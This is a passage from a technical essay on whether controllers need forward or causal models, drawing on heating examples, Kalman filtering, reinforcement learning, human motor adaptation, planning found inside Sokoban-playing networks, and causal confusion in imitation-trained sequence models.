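But m(t) − m(t − 1) equals u(t − 1), so a controller that cancels this signal follows exactly the predictive rule above. For this plant, a controller designed around an explicit simulation only needs to store one number, u(t − 1).

Model predictive control leads to the same rule. The controller's order has no effect on the next deviation, so with a horizon of one step every order gives the same value of the objective. With a horizon of two steps, the objective includes [e(t) + u(t − 1) + u(t)]², which is smallest when u(t) = −(e(t) + u(t − 1)). A delay therefore sets a minimum horizon, below which minimising the objective gives no basis for choosing one order over another.

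All three devices give the same orders, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the room. Each contains a small model in the structural sense, because the remembered order corresponds to heat that is on its way. The rule also carries information about the plant, because its multiplier depends on the heater's strength. With a heater half as strong, the best rule would multiply the deviation by 2. But only the device that compares possible orders has a forward model it can use for more than one purpose. The two-term rule can't be used to predict what would happen after an order of +3 degrees.

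The stored number need not even be described as a remembered action. Apart from its sign, it equals the present deviation minus the previous one, plus the one before that, and so on. An engineer could build the device to keep this alternating total without referring to actions.

The delay does require memory for the best performance. Two rooms can both be 1 degree too warm while cooling is on its way to only one of them, so they need different orders. Yamin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the maze with reversed controls.

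Predicting a more complicated plant takes more than one number, and errors in the model then matter more. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* says that the Smith predictor works well when the plant and the delay are known, but works less well when the model is wrong and may do badly if the delay varies a lot. The Smith predictor also can't stabilise a plant that is unstable without control. *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) credits Zvi Artstein with a later generalisation that can.

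### A filter that contains the plant's equations

The controller in this example reads the deviation exactly. With a noisy sensor, a high reading could mean a warm room or a bad measurement. If the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the standard optimal controller consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state, followed by a feedback gain. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) gives the filter as

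x̂(t + 1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L(y(t) − C x̂(t))

Here x̂ is the estimate of the state and y is the sensor reading. A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes what actions do to it, and C describes how it shows up in the readings. The first two terms predict the next state. The last term corrects the prediction by L times the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The controller then acts on the estimate as if it were exact:

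u(t) = −K x̂(t)

Zhu explains that this division is optimal in the linear case, a result known as the separation principle. In other cases the controller may need a full probability distribution over states, because a single best estimate can leave out information that affects the choice of action.

This is probably the best constructive argument for Bach's view. The filter contains an explicit forward model with the plant's coefficients, and the whole controller is optimal over long horizons and with unreliable sensors.

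However, the finished device doesn't need to keep those coefficients separate. Replacing u(t) in the filter with −K x̂(t) gives

x̂(t + 1) = (A − BK − LC) x̂(t) + L y(t)

An engineer can calculate the bracket in advance and install only the result, from which nobody could generally recover A and B.

Take a one-variable room in which A, B and C are all 1, the plant and the sensor each have noise with a variance of 1, and fuel is free. K is then 1 and L is about 0.618, and the whole controller becomes

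u(t + 1) = −0.618 (y(t) + u(t))

This is the rule for the delayed heater, multiplied by 0.618. The two rules are similar because this form of the filter uses each reading one step late. Under this rule, the variance of the room's deviation is 2.62, compared with 2.82 for the best rule that uses only the latest available reading. If the controller could act on each reading immediately, the best rule would be −0.618 times that reading, and it would need no memory. The commenter on Kennaway's post described this situation, in which full Bayesian inference gives the same outputs as a simple reaction.

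The filter needs memory when a single reading doesn't reveal part of the plant's state, such as heat stored in the walls. But the optimality result assumes that the engineer already knows A, B and C. It shows how to derive the best controller from a correct model, and leaves open whether a controller could perform as well without being given one.

### Storing values instead of predicting

A long horizon seems to call for foresight, because accepting a larger deviation now can reduce the total. Deviations of 3, 0 and 0, for example, are better than 2, 2 and 2. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe the evolution of life partly as an expansion of the distances and timescales over which organisms predict and control their surroundings. A bacterium tracks the local sugar concentration, while people may try to stabilise food prices for the coming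 century.

They add that the dimensions of this expansion needn't increase together, and one of their examples suggests that a distant goal may not require much foresight. An axolotl's cells rebuild a lost limb, and could perhaps do so by repeatedly reducing the difference between the limb's present shape and its target shape.

Reinforcement learning provides a more precise objection. Q-learning, a model-free method, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total cost that will follow if the controller takes that action and chooses as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

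new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [cost of the step + lowest Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the entry. The formula uses the next state that actually occurred, so the learner never has to predict it.

In the room with the delayed heater, let a state consist of the present deviation and the order on its way. Suppose there is no noise, the possible orders are −1, 0 and 1, α is 1, and every entry starts at zero. The room is 1 degree too warm and an order of −1 is on its way. If the learner orders −1 again, the next deviation is 0, so the immediate cost is 0. But from this second state, every order leads to a deviation of −1, which has a cost of 1. Once the learner has tried all three orders there, the lowest entry for that state is 1. The next time it orders −1 in the first state, the entry for that order also rises to 1. The entry for waiting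 (an order of 0) stays at 0, so the learner comes to wait, as the predictive rule does.

When choosing an action, the controller only compares three stored numbers. A deviation ten steps after an action can still affect these numbers, because repeated visits to the same states carry its effect back one step at a time. If the controller counts deviations indefinitely, giving later ones more weight takes more learning but doesn't require a larger table.

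A longer delay makes the table larger. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) reports the standard result that any problem with a delay can be converted into one without a delay by adding the actions taken since the last observation to the state. The best policy for the new problem is also best for the original. But with three possible orders and a ten-step delay, each temperature corresponds to 59,049 states, one for each possible sequence of orders. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) reports that the experience a learner needs grows exponentially with the delay.

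One alternative is to learn a forward model and use it to estimate the present state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that this keeps the state small but makes performance depend on the model's accuracy, and that errors can build up when each prediction is based on the previous one.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes another option, which is to learn a compact summary of recent history. For the heated room, the best choice depends only on the present deviation and the total of the orders that have not yet taken effect. That total has 21 possible values, while the orders themselves have 59,049 possible combinations. A learner that discovered this would have learned something about the plant, even if it never made a forecast.

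### Finding the best linear controller by trial

A model-free learner can also adjust the controller's gain directly. Policy gradient methods estimate how a small change to the controller would affect its performance, then adjust it in the direction that improves performance. In the noisy room with a one-step delay, a gain of 0.3 leaves a variance of 2.69 and a gain of 0.5 leaves 2.40, so a search starting at 0.3 would increase the gain and end near 0.46. If it could also adjust the weight given to the remembered order, it would find the predictive rule.

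Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that such a search finds the optimal controller. This wasn't obvious, because the cost is not a convex function of the gains, and such searches can get stuck on non-convex functions. They also proved that the data and computation needed grow at most polynomially with the relevant features of the problem.

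Mohammadi, Zare and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods*, proved that the required simulation time and number of cost measurements grow in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent should therefore only about double both. *On the Analysis of Model-free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) finds that an actor-critic method, which learns values alongside the policy, can need less data than a plain policy gradient.

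These proofs count against the claim that a good controller must have a forward model, either during learning or afterwards. But they concern the linear quadratic regulator, where the controller measures the plant's whole state. Controllers that can't do this can use a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The proofs also do little to show that a house would stay comfortable during training. Trying a bad gain is harmless in a simulator, but it could leave a real house cold for days.

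Learning a model often makes better use of experience. In the one-variable room without noise, two suitably different steps are enough to calculate A and B, and an engineer can then work out the best gain without further trials. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites several systems whose learned models improved performance with the same amount of real experience. It adds that model-free methods avoid the errors that come from predicting many steps ahead.

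*Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar comparison for state estimation. A recurrent network can learn to turn readings into estimates without any equations for the plant. But it must learn how to predict and correct from scratch, so it needs more data and is more sensitive to changes in the noise or the plant. A model can therefore be valuable when experience is limited, even if unlimited trial and error would make it unnecessary.

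### Reaching against an unfamiliar force

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, tested whether people learn a model of the forces on their arm. Eight subjects held the handle of a small robot and moved it 10 centimetres towards targets on a screen. The robot could push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's speed and direction. It exerted no force while the hand was still, so subjects couldn't feel before moving whether it would push.

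At first the force bent their normally straight movements into hooks. Over 1,000 movements the paths became nearly straight again, and many subjects said they no longer felt the force. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing on some trials, the hand went off course in roughly the opposite direction, and this after-effect grew with practice. A controller that only reacted to errors, with fixed gains, would have had nothing to correct on these trials, so subjects seem to have been cancelling a force they expected.

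The after-effects also appeared when subjects moved their arm to an area where they had never felt the force. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi concluded that the subjects hadn't simply memorised a force for each position and speed they had visited, and the result is good evidence for this. But they propose an inverse model rather than a forward model. An inverse model turns a desired movement into the force needed to produce it, which can improve the movement without allowing the subject to compare possible outcomes.

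Later experiments found that people learn about timing as well. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) made the force lag 50 milliseconds behind the hand's speed. People adapted to the delayed force, and their after-effects shifted in time, as they would if people expected the delay.

Someone could also resist an unfamiliar force by correcting errors more strongly, without learning anything about the force. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* compared this possibility with another, that people update a representation of the force during a single movement. In simulations, stronger corrections increased the force at the end of the movement, but in the experiment that force fell with practice. Weaker corrections didn't fit either, because they produced larger sideways errors than people made.

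Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, question what the after-effects show. If people learn to produce an opposing force, their path when the force disappears should nearly mirror their path when it first appeared. In an experiment with 22 participants, about half didn't show this mirror pattern at all, and most of the others showed it only partly.

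Moullet and colleagues suggest that people may instead learn to aim to one side of the target. A simulation of this strategy produced after-effects similar to the real ones, so we can't tell from an after-effect alone whether people have learned to aim differently or have learned a model of the forces at every speed. Aiming differently still requires learning how the perturbation shifts the hand, but it needs much less information than such a model.

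There is more direct evidence that people predict the results of their motor commands. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people push on a fixed handle to move a cursor. The cursor went off at an angle whatever they did, and they were told to ignore it. They gradually adapted anyway. Their hand never moved, so they had no hand movement to sense, which suggests that at least part of the error signal came from a prediction based on the command.

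In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue that unconscious adaptation has several components that serve different purposes. If so, some of these experiments may have conflicting results because they measure different mixtures of those components.

Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, had 22 people steer a moving platform while random forces disturbed it. When the road changed from narrow to wide, they largely kept their existing strategy, even though the wider road allowed looser control. Reacting robustly may be sensible when nobody can predict the disturbance.

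### Plans inside a model-free agent

Researchers can look for predictions directly in an artificial network. Two studies from 2025 examine networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks have an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, which does several rounds of internal computation before each move. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being trained to predict the next position.

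In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict two things from a network's activity at each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These classifiers were much more accurate than ones that saw only the board, and their predictions together formed routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

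They then changed the network's activity to see whether the agent would follow a different plan. In puzzles with a short and a long route, they suppressed the signal for the short route and added the signal for the first move of the long route. When the player had to take the long route, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. When the player had to push a box along the long route, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size worked in 34 per cent of cases or fewer. The routes represented in the network therefore influence what the agent does.

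In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another network with the same architecture. Some of its units, which they call path channels, store future moves. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and remove it if it leads nowhere.

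When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the 59 path channels at each step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board.

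The connections encode how each move changes a position, so Taufeeque and colleagues say the network has learned part of a transition model. This is close to a forward model in Bach's sense, because the agent uses it to develop possible futures and choose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the values in the path channels to Q-values, because information about good and bad outcomes spreads along a route in a similar way. But the values don't record a route's length, even though training penalised every extra step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first.

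So "model-free" describes how a learner was trained, not what it will contain. Sokoban also shows where storing a value for every position becomes impractical. A single puzzle with 30 free squares and four boxes has up to 712,530 arrangements of boxes and player, and the next puzzle has different walls. No table of reasonable size could cover them all, but a few rules about how moves change positions apply to every board.

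The findings don't show that every successful agent would plan. This architecture has units for every square and connects neighbouring squares, which makes it well suited to searching for routes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

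### Other trained controllers

Evidence from robots is less clear. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that the internal activity of OpenVLA, a network that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, contains information about how the scene changes. The paper presents this as a world model that emerged from model-free reinforcement learning, but according to Zhu, OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations. If Zhu is right, the network may have picked up the information from the demonstrators' choices, so the finding is weak evidence about what a controller learns by trial and error.

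Recurrent networks trained for control also develop regular internal patterns. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the networks' memories settle into stable cycles as they interact with an environment, across many tasks and training methods. The shape of a cycle corresponds to the network's behaviour. Such a cycle could keep a walking robot in step without the network predicting where the robot's feet will land.

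*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that a recurrent controller's memory tracks how much the total future penalty would change if the state changed slightly. Such a memory needn't include a forecast of the environment. But the main experiments used a training method that explicitly pushed the memory towards this quantity, so they don't show that ordinary training produces a memory that tracks it.

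The two kinds of content can also be hard to tell apart. In a one-variable linear problem, the future penalty is proportional to the square of the deviation from the set point, plus a constant, so the rate at which the penalty changes with the deviation is a fixed multiple of the deviation. A number in the controller's memory that rises and falls with the room's temperature could therefore be an estimate of the temperature or a measure of how strongly the future penalty depends on it.

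## Whether the model has to be causal

A controller can predict well and still be wrong about what its own actions do, as with the winter's log. That log was an extreme case because it contained no cold hours with the furnace off. In less extreme cases, a controller can correct the mistake if it records the relevant variables and its actions vary a little.

### Learning from a heating log

Let T be the indoor temperature, O the effect of the weather on it and H the effect of the heating, all in degrees from their averages:

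T = O + H

H = −0.9·O + n

The controller offsets nine tenths of the weather's effect. The term n is a small random variation in the heating, perhaps caused by a sticky valve, and is independent of the weather. Suppose O has a variance of 1 and n a variance of 0.01. An extra degree's worth of heating always makes the room 1 degree warmer.

A controller that recorded only T and H might fit a straight line to them. The slope of that line is the covariance of T and H divided by the variance of H. Since T equals 0.1·O + n, the slope is

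(−0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01) / (0.81 + 0.01) = −0.08 / 0.82 ≈ −0.10

The line makes heating appear to cool the room slightly. If the room were 1 degree too cold, a controller that relied on the line would cut the heating by about 10 degrees' worth.

If the controller also records O, a regression on both variables gives the correct slope of 1 for each. This works because n makes the heating differ between hours with the same weather. If n is zero, H is always −0.9·O, and the equations T = O + H and T = 0.1·O fit every hour equally well, though heating warms the room only in the first. More records wouldn't help, because every new hour would also fit both equations.

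### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and later inflation to that of a room with a fairly good one. He started from the equation MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V its velocity (how often it changes hands), P the price level and y output. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, then raised it to 7.5 per cent when velocity fell. Inflation stayed fairly low throughout, so someone who compared only money growth and inflation might conclude that money has no effect on prices.

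Friedman himself attributed the central bank's success largely to a better causal theory. Many central banks had improved at about the same time, and he thought this was because they had stopped believing that the quantity of money didn't matter. He admitted that this was an oversimplification, but if he was right, the banks became better controllers because they had a better causal model of the economy.

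The economist Nick Rowe illustrates the statistical problem with a driver who presses the accelerator harder on hills to keep a steady speed. In a passage Durusau quotes on a blog, Rowe says adding the hills to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because the result reflects only the driver's forecasting errors. The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) seems to contradict him. It uses nearly the same equations as the heating example and finds that a regression on both the weather and the heating recovers the true effects, as long as control isn't perfect.

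The blog post and Rowe differ about why the controller's action varies when the recorded conditions stay the same. The blog post assumes that the variation is accidental, like n. Rowe's driver is responding to something the statistician hasn't recorded, such as a headwind. Suppose draughts with a variance of 0.01 also affect the room, and the controller senses them and offsets nine tenths of their effect. If the log includes the weather but not the draughts, the estimated effect of a degree's worth of heating is 0.50, half the true value. With no accidental variation, the estimate is negative again.

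### Causation without correlation

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller that uses integral action to cancel a slowly varying random disturbance. In terms of heating, the correlations over 1,000 seconds were as follows:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
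| Weather and heating | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 could be due to chance in this simulation. As in Powers's tracking task, the output mirrors a disturbance that the controller can't sense directly.

Many methods for inferring causes from observations assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are uncorrelated only when the causal structure requires it. A controller works by making two causal effects cancel, which undermines the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence. Kennaway shows that the cancellation persists when the controller's settings change. Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much. When he left a tenth of its variance unmeasured, the correlation between the room's temperature and the sum of the heating and the measured disturbance was only 0.13, compared with 1 if he had measured all of it.

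Experiments can reveal the causes, but they may mislead someone who doesn't know that a controller is present. A candle beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, and an observer might wrongly infer that the furnace detects candles. Powers proposed applying a disturbance that should change a variable and checking whether the variable stays the same. If it does, something is probably controlling it.

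Kennaway's controller works well without any of this information, so the misleading correlations are a problem only for a controller that uses its own records to work out what to do.

### Varying the action on purpose

A controller can create the variation it needs. System identification is the branch of engineering that estimates a plant's equations from its inputs and outputs. It usually requires "persistent excitation", which means that the input keeps varying in enough different ways to separate all the unknown quantities. Constant heating can show how warm a room eventually gets, but not how quickly the temperature responds to a change.

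To learn what an action does under feedback, an engineer needs some of the variation in that action to come from something other than the controller's usual rule. The engineer can add random nudges, move the set point or change the gain. In the heating example with n at zero, suppose the controller offsets nine tenths of the weather's effect in some weeks and half in others. Then T is 0.1·O in the first kind of week and 0.5·O in the second. Only the equation T = O + H fits both, so the engineer can work out the effect of heating by using data from both kinds of week.

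Nudges make the room less steady. Suppose unrecorded influences with a variance of 0.01 also affect the temperature, and the controller raises or lowers the heating at random by d degrees' worth in each of N hours. This adds Nd² to the total squared deviation, and the standard error of the estimated effect of heating is

0.1 / √(Nd²)

The accuracy of the estimate depends only on the total squared deviation that the nudges add. A standard error of 0.1 requires a total of 1, which the controller can reach with 100 nudges of 0.1 degrees or 4 nudges of 0.5 degrees.

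The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this conflict in the early 1960s and called the subject dual control, because each action both regulates the plant and provides information about it. For example, suppose a room is 2 degrees too warm, and pushing its new control lever up is equally likely to heat or cool it. The sensor registers only changes of at least half a degree. The controller can do nothing, or it can push the lever far enough to change the temperature by half a degree and see which way it goes. After that test, it can bring the room to the set point in the next step.

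| Horizon | Do nothing | Test the lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 steps | 8 | 4.25 |

Testing the lever leaves a deviation of 1.5 or 2.5 degrees, so the average squared deviation is 4.25. A controller that counts only the next deviation should never touch the lever, but one that counts the next two should test it.

This is a strong argument for Bach's view, because here a controller with a longer horizon benefits from finding out what its actions cause. But it only has to learn which direction the lever works in, and it doesn't need to calculate the value of the test. Dual control problems can be solved exactly only for small examples, so engineers often add random nudges. Model-free learners make similar discoveries by occasionally trying actions at random.

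### Telling one's own effects from the world's

An animal's movements change what it senses, so it has to separate those changes from changes that come from outside. The physiologist Erich von Holst called the first kind reafference and the second exafference. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, quote his example that a branch can stimulate the same receptors in a person's hand whether the person or the wind shakes it.

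They also describe von Holst's experiments with Horst Mittelstaedt on flies. A fly in a rotating striped cylinder turns its body to compensate for the apparent motion. When the fly turns by itself in a stationary cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but it doesn't compensate. The usual explanation, as with tickling oneself, is that a forward model predicts the sensory result of the movement, and the fly subtracts this prediction from what it senses. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which switched the positions of its eyes. When the fly next moved, it began to spin. If a turn should produce a visual shift of −10 degrees but the switched eyes register +10, subtracting the prediction leaves an apparent outside motion of 20 degrees.

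People have a similar mechanism, but it seems to cover particular motor commands and not everything a person causes. The world looks still when we move our eyes normally, but appears to move when we press gently on one eye with a finger, although we cause the eye to move in both cases.

A model can predict what follows an action without separating the action's effects from those of the environment. In an earlier experiment that Wilkins and Stathis discuss, a two-legged robot learned a forward model while walking on flat ground, then used its prediction errors to stay upright on slopes. Its model included the pull of gravity among the expected results of its movements. This caused no problems on Earth, but the robot would probably fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

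Wilkins and Stathis solve this by including "do nothing" among the possible actions. Their network learns to predict how the agent's observations will change after each action. The predicted change for doing nothing estimates the outside effects. Subtracting it from the predicted change for another action estimates what that action adds. If a room would cool by 1 degree with the heating off and warm by 1 degree with it on, the heating's own effect is 2 degrees.

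They tested the method in three simulations. In the first, an agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the network correctly attributed the effect of gravity to the outside world. In the second, the video game Freeway, the network separated the movement of the agent's chicken from that of the passing cars. In the third, an agent could turn its view while standing on a platform that also turned. The network recovered both rotations even when they cancelled out, helped by a colour that showed which way the platform was about to turn. The evidence is mostly graphs and images of predicted and actual changes, and it covers effects only one step ahead.

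The method also needs suitable experience. With only the winter's log, the network could not reliably predict the effect of doing nothing in a cold room. Wilkins and Stathis also assume the agent chooses its actions based only on what it currently observes. They say this may be unrealistic for animals, whose actions can depend on bodily states they don't sense.

### Models that treat their own output as evidence

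A similar mistake occurs in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from earlier ones. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens when such a model learns from records of an expert and then acts in the expert's place.

In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the records leave out how the expert knew. In the records, whichever box is opened contains the prize. A model trained on these records that chooses a box at random therefore predicts the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is one half. The model makes this error, which they call a "self-delusion", because it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as the expert's choice was. The correct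 calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged.

It can also stop a model from learning from failure. In another example there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, to a third of what they were. But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies the odds by 6. Overall, they change by a factor of

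(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2

So each loss makes the model more confident in the machine that just failed. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays each. Two of the three models that made this mistake mostly played a wrong machine, while all three that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best one.

The error disappears if the model can observe whatever the expert's choices depended on. Otherwise, an expert who knows the hidden facts can show the model what to do in the situations its own actions lead to. Ortega and colleagues thought that correcting the error from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem.

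Later work found that a model can also learn from the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches stayed the same in every game, and the other five varied. The experts knew those five settings, but the network wasn't given them. After training on the experts' games, the network greatly overestimated the chance that its own attempts would work. Further training on its own games, including the failures, reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so it mainly became better at predicting when it would fail.

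Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about the model's own future actions. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins. A player who chooses hearts first wins half the time, regardless of later choices, and one who starts with diamonds but later chooses hearts loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners start with hearts, because few who start with diamonds go on to choose two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with hearts, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more and win. If it trains repeatedly on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with diamonds rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths.

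They proved that such retraining eventually leads to the best policy in tasks of this kind, which have a fixed number of steps. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5). Both experiments used small networks and simple games, so they are little guide to how large these errors are in big language models.

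### How much causal knowledge a planner needs

A controller that compares possible actions has to know what each would lead to, and the heating example shows how badly a correlation can mislead it. But it can still rely on correlations for things it doesn't influence. In winter, a rising barometer often precedes a clear, cold night, so a heating controller could start warming the house early when the barometer rises. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure causes the cold, because it can't change the pressure. If someone resets the barometer's needle, the forecast will fail, and knowing how the instrument works would then help. Adapting to outside interventions like this is a harder task, which Richens and Everitt's theorem covers.

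A planner can usually do without counterfactuals as well. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, distinguish two questions that a hockey player might ask after passing the puck. "What if I had taken a shot?" is about the likely result of a different action in the same situation. "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" also takes into account what actually happened. Answering the second question requires a causal model that goes beyond the probabilities an agent can learn from experience. A controller needs only the first kind of answer to choose its next action. A past failure may reveal a condition that still holds, such as damp pellets in the stove, but the controller needs that information only to predict what will happen now.

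Schulte and Poupart's main argument gives a reason not to treat causal knowledge as a further requirement. When an agent learns from its own actions, they say, nothing hidden from it can influence both its choices and their results, because it knows what its choices depend on. This supports Nayebi's assumption that a result is equally likely whether the agent chooses the action or an outside intervention sets it. An ordinary forward model learned this way is already causal. Ortega and colleagues similarly note that control theorists usually treat actions as labels that select which probabilities apply, rather than as events to predict. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes an agent that tries out policies in its environment as intervening.

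In Schulte and Poupart's example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and half of these shots score. If a coach ordered a shot whenever the player was close, only a quarter would score, because the player would be injured half the time. A coach who can't tell whether the player is injured might expect half to score, but the player, who knows about the injury, wouldn't make this mistake.

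The objection seems right, but it depends on two conditions, and the heating example can violate either. The controller must account for everything that influenced its action. If it leaves out the weather, it estimates a slope of −0.10, even though all the data come from its own behaviour. It must also have taken different actions in the same situation, which it never does when n is zero.

The first condition is harder to meet when different parts of a system have different information. A car's stability control may brake a wheel because of a skid that the navigation computer can't detect. If that computer were trained on the car's records, it might infer that braking causes skids. Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent is "transparent to itself", which is reasonable for a simple program but less so for an animal with reflexes.

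When both conditions hold, even model-free learning produces causal knowledge. By Schulte and Poupart's argument, an entry in a Q-learning table estimates the total penalty that would follow if an outside intervention set the action. The table can therefore correctly estimate how the controller's actions affect its future deviations without predicting the next temperature. Wilkins and Stathis, by contrast, suspect that model-free agents learn only associations between actions and results.

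## Where set points come from and what happens when they change

A stored table of penalties can be causally correct and still become useless when the set point changes, because every entry assumes a particular set point. If a household that has always wanted its room at 18 °C starts to worry more about damp, the old entries no longer indicate what to do. So a controller's need for a model may depend on how its set points change. Bach's definition of an agent includes a set-point generator but does not specify what the generator is.

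### Designers, inheritance and higher loops

When a person sets the dial, the thermostat can't tell a sensible setting from a slip of the hand.

Animals inherit some of their set points. The human body stays near 37 °C, presumably because animals whose inherited controls held a worse temperature left fewer offspring. An inherited target doesn't always come with a fixed way of reaching it. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of flatworms whose heads disintegrate in barium. The worms then grow new heads that function in barium, after changes in only a handful of genes. Similarly, a newt's kidney tubule normally has 8 to 10 cells around it, but when experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round to form the same tube. Pezzulo and Levin treat anatomy as a set point, by which they mean only a preferred state towards which the system moves. It is less clear whether the cells store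 that state anywhere, since simple local rules of growth might produce the same tube.

In Powers's theory, most of an animal's set points are the outputs of higher control loops. Some heating systems have two such levels. An upper loop measures the room's temperature and sets a target for the water in the radiators, and a lower loop adjusts the gas to keep the water at that target. If the room is 1 degree too cold, the upper loop might raise the water's target from 40 to 50 °C. If the gas pressure then drops, the lower loop opens the valve further, and the upper loop doesn't have to detect the drop. On Powers's view, a driver who drifts towards the kerb changes the target angle of the steering wheel, which changes the targets for arm position and muscle tension.

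### What sets the highest set point

This arrangement could lead to an infinite regress, because if every set point comes from a higher loop with its own set point, there can be no highest loop.

Powers ends the regress by proposing that the body compares certain intrinsic variables, such as its temperature, with set points that come from the genes. When one of these variables stays away from its set point, a separate process makes random changes to the hierarchy until the error falls. Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built in the late 1940s, worked similarly. If one of its variables left a safe range, the machine changed its own connections at random until the variable stayed within the range. Neither process predicts what a change will do, so even a set-point generator that learns can work without a forward model.

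A simpler reply is that a fixed set point needs no higher-level system to set it. A thermostat whose dial has rusted at 18 °C still has a set point. This seems right, and it also means that the generator in Bach's definition can't always be another controller. If it always were, no finite system would count as an agent.

One might still object that an inherited or rusted-in target doesn't really belong to the system. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) suggests a way to tell which targets do. Its set points matter to an agent's viability, and the agent is "vulnerable" in that departures from them make it worse at regulating itself. A starving animal finds it harder to look for food, whereas a thermostat works equally well in a cold room. However, this only covers targets related to survival, and not the higher target of a person on hunger strike, which conflicts with the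 body's needs.

### Targets that move ahead of need

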